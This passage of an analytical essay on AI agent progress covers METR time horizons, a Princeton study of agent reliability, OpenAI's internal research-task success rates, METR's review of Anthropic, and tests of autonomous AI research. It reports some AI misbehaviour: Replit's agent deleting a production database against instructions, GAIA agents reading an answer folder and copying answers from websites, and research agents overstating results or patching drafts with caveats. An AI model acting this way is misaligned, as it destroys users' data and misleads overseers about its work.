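Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that the horizon would reach a work-month of 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027, more than a year before that range begins.

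The autumn 2028 date depends on the starting point, the growth rate, the success rate and whose time METR uses. Changing one of these at a time gives other dates:

| Assumption | When the horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months, 50% success | autumn 2028 |
| True starting point only 2.7 hours | autumn 2029 |
| Doubling every 131 days, as in Time Horizon 1.1 since 2023 | early 2029 |
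| Doubling every seven months, as in the 2025 paper | mid-2030 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | spring to autumn 2029 |
| Time of people who know the project | mid-2029 to early 2030 |

The 80% row uses ratios from 25% (Mythos Preview) to 9% (Opus 4.5), and the last row uses the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers. Because the horizon is growing fast, the date moves by only a year even if METR has overstated the current horizon tenfold. If the doubling time stays the same, requiring 80% success on projects measured by maintainers' time moves the date to early 2031, using the larger adjustment for each.

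The growth rate could fall or rise. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written soon after Time Horizon 1.1, had also put growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of companies' computing budgets that they couldn't keep increasing it much faster than their total spending. The slowdown hadn't shown up by November, when METR's figure was still tenfold a year. Growth could also speed up, since METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already accelerating AI development. If that feedback gets stronger, forecasts that assume a constant doubling time would underestimate growth.

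A 2,000-hour task is harder to define. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that nobody could easily split up, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much of an employee's work in a year is also a series of shorter jobs, and an agent with a horizon well below 2,000 hours might be able to take over a lot of it. But the employee also learns from one job to the next and deals with colleagues who change their minds, and an agent could reach 2,000 hours on METR's scale without being able to do either.

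The scale would also still mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent with a 2,000-hour horizon in software might, for example, have a horizon 1,000 times shorter, or two hours, in another field. At 3.6 months per doubling, that field would be about three years behind. The 2028 date therefore isn't a forecast of AGI by OpenAI's definition, which covers most paid work, unless other fields catch up quickly.

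METR probably couldn't confirm a 2,000-hour horizon, about one working year, with its present method. Having two people do each of 50 year-long tasks would take 100 person-years of skilled work. Even if they all worked at the same time, the results would take a year, and at the current pace horizons would be ten times as long by then.

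## The Princeton study of agent reliability

METR's time horizon is based on how often an agent succeeds. It doesn't show whether the agent would fail at the same tasks tomorrow, whether it can tell when it has failed, or how much damage its failures do. In 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database against its instructions, and an agent could do that once a month and still have an excellent success rate.

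Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure these other qualities in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. If they are right, an agent may perform a task impressively in a demonstration years before anyone can trust it to do the same work unsupervised.

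### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The team took its four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long judged reliability by more than average performance. Consistency means an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means it copes with changed conditions. Predictability means its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the study's narrow sense, means its failures do limited harm. The team split these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

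| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether the runs use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Tool faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
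| Robustness | Environment | How much survives when data formats and field names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much survives when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether, say, 80% confidence goes with 80% success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
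| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs in which the agent breaks no rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Three of the formulas are enough to follow the results. If *p̂* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

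prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that drops from 80% to 68% when people phrase their requests differently scores 0.85.

Brier score = 1 − the average over all tasks of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.01 for a success and 0.81 for a failure.

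The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide the rare disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

### Two agents with 80% accuracy

An airline might test two customer service agents that each handle 80% of requests correctly. The steady agent always solves the same 80% and always fails the rest. Its outcome consistency is 1, and its pass^5, the chance that five attempts at a request all succeed, is 80%. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any request. Its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or 33%.

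The airline could learn which requests the steady agent gets wrong and send those to its staff. It can't do that with the erratic agent, which might grant a refund to one passenger and refuse it to another in the same position. But if a program could reliably spot wrong results, a second attempt would raise the erratic agent's success rate to 96%, while the steady agent's would stay at 80%.

If the steady agent reports 80% confidence on every request, it is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.84, but the airline can't use its confidence to decide which results to check. If it reports 95% on the requests it solves and 10% on the others, its Brier score rises to 0.996, and the airline can check the low-confidence results.

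The study ran each task only five times, which slightly inflates the consistency score because a few runs can agree by luck. The erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains that the formula for outcome consistency in the paper's first version gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. An agent that solved a task four times out of five got no more credit than one that solved it twice. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that first version, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. With the corrected formula and newer models, the scores range from 0.55 to 0.87 when averaged over both benchmarks.

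### How the team ran the tests

The two benchmarks were a set of 165 questions from GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench, in which a simulated passenger asks for something like a refund or a different flight. The agent has to follow the airline's rules, and it succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state.

Besides the five ordinary runs, the team tested agents on five new versions of each instruction, which GPT-4o wrote with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. In other runs, the team changed field names and date formats, or injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 20%. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the logs for broken rules.

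The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* lists several kinds of error. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy barred it from canceling, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Some tasks were ambiguous, and some involved changes to flights on dates that had already passed.

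These errors had a large effect on the scores. Princeton HAL's *Agent* shows that OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 72.3% of runs on the 26 good tasks but only 49.6% on all 50, so it got credit in just 25% of runs on the faulty ones. The errors also made agents look overconfident, because an agent that correctly solved a task and said so could still be marked wrong if the answer key was wrong. But dropping the faulty tasks leaves a very small test, where each task is worth almost four percentage points.

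GAIA had problems that made agents look too good. Princeton HAL found that agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers and that file names revealed which benchmark they were taking. In many cases, agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The team closed these loopholes for the final version of the paper. It also fixed a fault that made agents fail every task with an Excel file.

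### What improved and what hardly did

The table compares three models on τ-bench, using figures from Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even when it was new, so the table somewhat exaggerates how much the best models improved.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
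|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tool-fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled while outcome consistency barely changed, which illustrates the study's main finding. This result is easy to misread, because an agent that always fails also gets a high consistency score. On GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 models got only 12.9% of answers right but tied for the highest outcome consistency.

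A passenger would care more about how many requests an agent gets right every time, and that number rose a lot. The accuracy figures for the three models in the table fit three runs per task, not the five that the paper describes (79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, for example). Assuming three runs, GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time, and Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three. So the claim that reliability has hardly improved is true of consistency, which the study defines separately from accuracy, but not of the chance that an agent will do a job correctly several times in a row.

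Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton HAL. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models can do the same task in more ways.

#### Confidence

The study counts calibration among the clear improvements. Part of that improvement on τ-bench may reflect higher accuracy, because an overconfident agent can become well calibrated if its accuracy rises to match its confidence. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would have a calibration score of 0.31 with Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.90 with GPT-5.5's. The models' actual scores were 0.33 and 0.89.

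GAIA provides better evidence of a real improvement. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 there. It got 62.8% of the answers right, so it would have scored 0.73 if it had claimed 90% confidence every time.

Discrimination is more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. It is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so random confidence levels would score 0.5. Recent models generally have better discrimination than earlier ones on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest are worse. Princeton HAL gives the least accurate model on GAIA a score of 0.73 and the most accurate, which got 79.2% of the answers right, only 0.57. The most accurate model's confidence was therefore almost no help in finding its wrong answers.

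#### Rule violations

Compliance improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. The most common violation across the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The violations became rarer but not much milder. The study gives each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. The average for runs with a violation was 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.6 for GPT-5.5. An airline with thousands of calls a day would still have a serious problem if 6% of them involved such a mistake. GPT-4o, which is much older than the newest models it judged, made all of these judgments, and the team acknowledges that this kind of automatic judging has reliability problems.

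#### Tool faults and rewording

Agents coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed, but 11 kept less than 90% when the wording changed. Rewording had less effect on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense. In GAIA's open-ended tasks, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search and never recover.

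The comparison isn't quite fair, because the test with tool faults was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiments followed this code, a fault reached the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The reworded questions also weren't always equivalent to the originals. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a sample rewording names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them.

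Still, the sensitivity to wording matters to anyone watching a demonstration, because the company can try many phrasings and film the one that works, while customers will use their own words.

### How far the results apply

The team tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. Starace's experiments on GAIA showed how much the scaffold can change accuracy, and the Princeton group has seen this too. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, a member of the team, announced that CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results, was "solved". Opus 4.5 had done it with Claude Code as its scaffold. Princeton HAL's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter* reproduces his post. A better scaffold might also improve consistency, for example by making an agent check its work in the same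 way each time. The team plans to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

The study's settings may also have hidden some progress. The team turned off deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where it could, but reasoning models don't offer this option, so they ran on default settings. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so they may look less consistent than they would if every model had run with the same settings.

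A bigger limitation is the age of the models. In late November 2026 the dashboard still showed the same 15 models, none newer than May, so it has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The models added for the final version of the paper fit the earlier pattern. They were noticeably more accurate, but reliability improved only slightly on τ-bench, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. That makes it plausible that the pattern has continued, but nobody has run this test on the much stronger models released since.

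Another objection is that variation can be good. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and 500 attempts at a mathematics problem are more useful if they use different approaches. The team accepts this and suggests that users leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose. That is reasonable for metrics that measure whether an agent acts in the same order each time, but it is harder to think of a job in which an agent should get the answer right only some of the time.

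### The march of nines

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of a long wait between a good demonstration and a dependable product. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on them from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that this experience had left him "very unimpressed by demos". Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

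Karpathy calls what followed a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He thinks each nine takes about the same amount of work and that a demonstration usually shows only the first. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

Out of 1,000 trips, a car that is 90% reliable fails on 100, one that is 99% reliable fails on ten, and one that is 99.9% reliable fails on one. The step from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points to the success rate, but the step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9. On a chart of accuracy, progress therefore seems to stall just as the system becomes good enough to use.

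By 2026 self-driving was a real but limited service. Waymo said in February it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, 12 years after Karpathy's perfect ride. Karpathy doesn't think self-driving will be finished until people no longer need a driving licence. He also told Patel that remote staff help the cars more than passengers might expect, so the companies have moved the person out of sight instead of removing them. He admitted he didn't know the details of how Waymo works.

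Karpathy limits the argument to work where failure does serious harm. He thinks it applies to most professional software, because one mistake could expose millions of people's personal data. He makes an exception for "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program to an AI model and uses the result without examining the code closely. If a homemade recipe app crashes, its owner can ask the model to fix it. This exception helps explain why coding agents spread so quickly, since programmers can usually test or review the code before it does damage.

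Patel argued that other AI agents might not take as long as self-driving cars did. Much of that delay came from teaching cars to recognise their surroundings and interpret unusual situations, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Language models already have a lot of general understanding, so using one in a new profession might be more like bringing a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this understanding came without extra work, and said the models still had many gaps. He added that software engineering covers far more kinds of situation than driving.

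Patel's point is a good reason to expect each additional nine of reliability to take fewer years, but agents still need those nines. GPT-5.5 had plenty of general understanding but still failed a fifth of τ-bench's airline requests.

### Whether capability brings reliability with it

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so greater capability might eventually solve the problem by itself. The mathematics supports this more than the study's conclusion might suggest. Average outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is the agent's overall accuracy. This minimum rises from 0.36 at 80% accuracy to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

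*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* replies that this holds only near perfection, and that today's agents are a long way from it. Newer models are still far from perfect on harder work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them. Its average score was 77.4%, which suggests that it often did much of a task without finishing it. Developers keep writing harder benchmarks, so there will probably always be tasks in this range, but agents could still approach perfection on the easier work that many people are paid to do.

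Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before its owner can stop worrying about its reliability in unsupervised, high-stakes work. Like Karpathy, they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. They therefore reject a straight-line projection of their reliability scores, which would put perfectly reliable agents about three years away.

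Tesla's two or three nines in five years are one nine every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time today would need five to seven and a half years to reach 99.99%. METR's figures suggest a faster pace. If an agent's risk of failure is constant throughout a task, then when its time horizon becomes ten times as long, it will fail about a tenth as often on any short task. Horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, which would add roughly one nine a year and bring the same agent to 99.99% in three years.

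The three-year figure is probably too optimistic for most jobs. It applies a trend from METR's software tasks to other work and assumes a constant risk of failure, but agents often fail at particular short tasks every time. Karpathy's pace may be too slow, though, because he said that each nine takes the same amount of work, not the same amount of time. AI companies have far more money than Tesla's team had, and their own agents now do part of the work. Calibration and rule-following also improved quickly, and the Princeton team suspects this is because companies trained for them. If so, consistency might improve faster once companies train for it too.

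The wait also depends on the job. If a person reviews everything before it takes effect, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be very useful and may never need to reach 99%. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds or managed a database on its own. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be one reason agents have affected the economy only gradually despite doing so well on benchmarks.

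The study didn't test people on the same metrics, which limits its use for forecasting AGI. Most definitions of AGI require an agent to match or beat humans, not to be nearly perfect, and people also make mistakes and give different answers on different days. They typically score above 90% on GAIA, well short of 99.9%. Human drivers are much more reliable, making about one mistake every seven years by Patel's estimate. An agent could therefore match human reliability in some office jobs long before it reached the level that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes work.

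## Success rates of agents doing research work inside AI companies

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for work that its own researchers had given to coding agents. Between those two releases, Google published a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Benchmarks like those the Princeton team used consist of tasks written for testing, but these figures come from actual use, so they include vague requests and broken tools. They also cover the work that matters most for timelines, because many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI will take over AI research.

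### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

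| Task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference code (software that runs a finished model) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in broader categories of work, agents succeeded more often at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%).

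In September, OpenAI said it produced these numbers with an "agentic classifier", an AI system that sorted tasks by estimated human time and judged whether the agent had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This probably favours work with clear results, since it's harder to tell whether an agent gave good advice about which experiment to run. The classifier may also miss errors, and TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can need substantial correction.

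In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, and the total success rate, with or without human help, would be above 70%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its methods between the two reports. But it helps explain OpenAI's claim in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails most day-long tasks on its own could still meet this definition if someone keeps correcting it.

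### Why the trend is hard to read

OpenAI warns that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose researchers give agents only monitoring tasks, where they succeed 79% of the time, and inference coding tasks, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task.

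Changes in what OpenAI's researchers delegated to agents may have affected the success rate. Between January and August, they made notably more use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the two tasks with the highest success rates. But they also began to delegate higher-level work, which would tend to lower the rate. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

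Changes in the mix of tasks probably don't explain the whole increase. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and other measures of agents' abilities also rose quickly over that period. But the published rates aren't enough to work out how much agents improved on a fixed set of research tasks.

### Naam's nine and 16 minutes

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these data show that popular charts of AI progress are badly misleading. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research, projected success on tasks more than 100 times as long as the companies' data support.

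Naam estimated these six-hour and nine-hour horizons, which METR hadn't measured directly, using a rule of thumb that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five points it gains on a general capabilities index. METR's own results suggest a somewhat smaller gap. The best public models have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. Applying the ratios of 80% to 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 (9%) and Mythos Preview (25%) gives an 80% horizon of about two and a half to seven hours, which is 9 to 25 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

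Much of the remaining gap may arise because METR and OpenAI count the working time of different people. METR's times are for people new to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know their code well, a task it rates at 16 minutes could take between 80 minutes and nearly five hours on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges this difference but puts it at no more than tenfold, which is too little to explain a gap of 33 or 41 times. The difference could explain most or all of a gap of 9 to 25 times. But OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time "a human" would take, so this explanation is a guess.

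Ambiguous and impossible requests matter too, and they have a much greater effect at 80% success than at 50%. Consider an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours whose odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its 80% horizon is 6.75 hours. Now suppose that some requests are impossible, so that the agent always fails them whatever their length:

| Share of impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
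|---|---|---|
| None | 27 h | 6.75 h |
| 10% | 22 h | 3.4 h |
| 15% | 19 h | 1.7 h |
| 19% | 17 h | 20 min |
| 20% or more | 17 h or less | none |

If 19% of requests are impossible, the agent must succeed at almost 99% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on very short tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faults in the agents' tools, and thinks uncertainty about the adjustment changes little. But in this example, an error of four percentage points in the share of impossible requests changes the 80% horizon fivefold.

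Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates supports this. It assumes that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and fits the type of curve METR uses to the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
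|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, but at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months it would have grown almost fourfold. The 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% result is unreliable because it requires extending the curve far below two hours, and a small change in the data shifts it substantially. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since Naam's number includes the upward adjustment.

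Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean a researcher can hand an agent many hours of work and expect it to be completed. The data are weaker evidence that METR's chart is wrong, because the two sides may be measuring time differently. By either measure, though, OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The Princeton team found a similar pattern on its benchmarks.

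### METR's review of Anthropic

Although agents often fail at this work, METR named AI in its November review as the main reason Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

The review compared the company's recent pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, on well-specified tasks only. The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's benchmark scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's report as saying that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more.) METR's overall judgement was less precise, and it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

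METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, so if Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one, AI would account for nearly ten months of the extra year. But METR says other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The best-known objection concerns the index. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that Claude Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which would have caused a one-off jump. Without the jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR didn't rely mainly on the index, which was only the part of its analysis that Anthropic left in. That may be true, but readers can't see the other evidence and would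 have to take it on trust.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares the company with its competitors instead of with its own past, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding directly challenges METR's 80% figure. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

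Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions to METR's original report, which was about 100 pages long, make the findings harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second makes sense only if the methods work. But a company about to sell shares also benefits when investors hear that its research is accelerating and can't examine why.

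METR seems to have reached its own view. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the assessment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

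The doubling estimate is reasonable but could easily be off by half in either direction. An index of easily graded tasks may also overstate how much the models have improved at other tasks.

### How unreliable agents can speed up research

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them, not by contributing on its own. An assistant can save time even if it fails more than half the time.

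Suppose a researcher needs to do a task that takes *t* hours by hand. Briefing an agent and checking its result takes *r* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The expected time is

*r* + (1 − *p*) · *t*

The expected time is less than *t* whenever *p* is greater than *r*/*t*. For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to brief and check, the agent saves time if it succeeds on more than 17% of attempts. At March's 23% success rate, the expected time is 2 hours 49 minutes, which saves 6%. At October's 46%, it is 2 hours 7 minutes, which saves 29%. If briefing and checking took a full hour, the agent would have saved 13% in October but lost time in March, in the same way that the Answer.AI team lost time with Devin.

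The gain is larger when the researcher doesn't need every task done. An Anthropic researcher quoted by Rodriguez said that people there find promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each of ten ideas needs a three-hour experiment, and the researcher spends five hours briefing and checking ten agents, a 46% success rate yields four or five working experiments. Those would have taken almost 14 hours by hand, so the speedup is 2.8-fold. The researcher can drop the other ideas, though some of them might have been good ones that the agents implemented badly.

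Checking the agent's work is the weak point in both calculations. If a faulty experiment looks fine, the researcher may spend weeks building on a false result. Agents are most useful where a person can spot failures quickly, and monitoring a training run is probably easier to check than new inference software.

OpenAI's researchers act as if agents are useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of what staff would actually give up.

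AI also speeds up a whole company less than it speeds up individual employees. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Even if the estimate were right, the company as a whole could still be working only twice as fast. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast.

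AI may speed up deciding what to try less than it speeds up the rest of research. OpenAI's staff said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pre-training researchers had developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them still felt better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last. At Anthropic, Claude did almost none of the research work from start to finish early in the year. By August it was doing about a quarter, with people supervising.

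### Two tests of research without help

Company data can't clearly show how agents would perform without people choosing ideas or correcting mistakes. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

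The task had a measurable result, so the agents could check their own progress. Their failure suggests that automatic feedback isn't enough when an agent also needs a good new idea. But one method is a small sample, and most human researchers wouldn't have invented it either.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one about personas and one about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as conference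 reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the experiments were badly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The persona paper did get 3 out of 4 for originality.

The agents began with ideas close to those of the human authors, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets, and that one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

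The agents had warning that their papers were bad. As instructed, they got AI reviews of their drafts, and the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later pointed out. In dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of running better experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures weren't due solely to Opus or its scaffold. But two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review would have been inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company could also submit many AI-written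 papers and mention only those that were accepted.

Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so they can't show that today's agents would fail in the same way. But they show why an agent's success rate on delegated tasks doesn't measure its success rate at research. At OpenAI, a person decides that a task is worth doing before an agent starts it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to make such decisions themselves. A supervisor who read the first day's results could have told them to find a larger dataset while they still had five days and most of their money left.

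## The Remote Labor Index: agents on paid freelance projects

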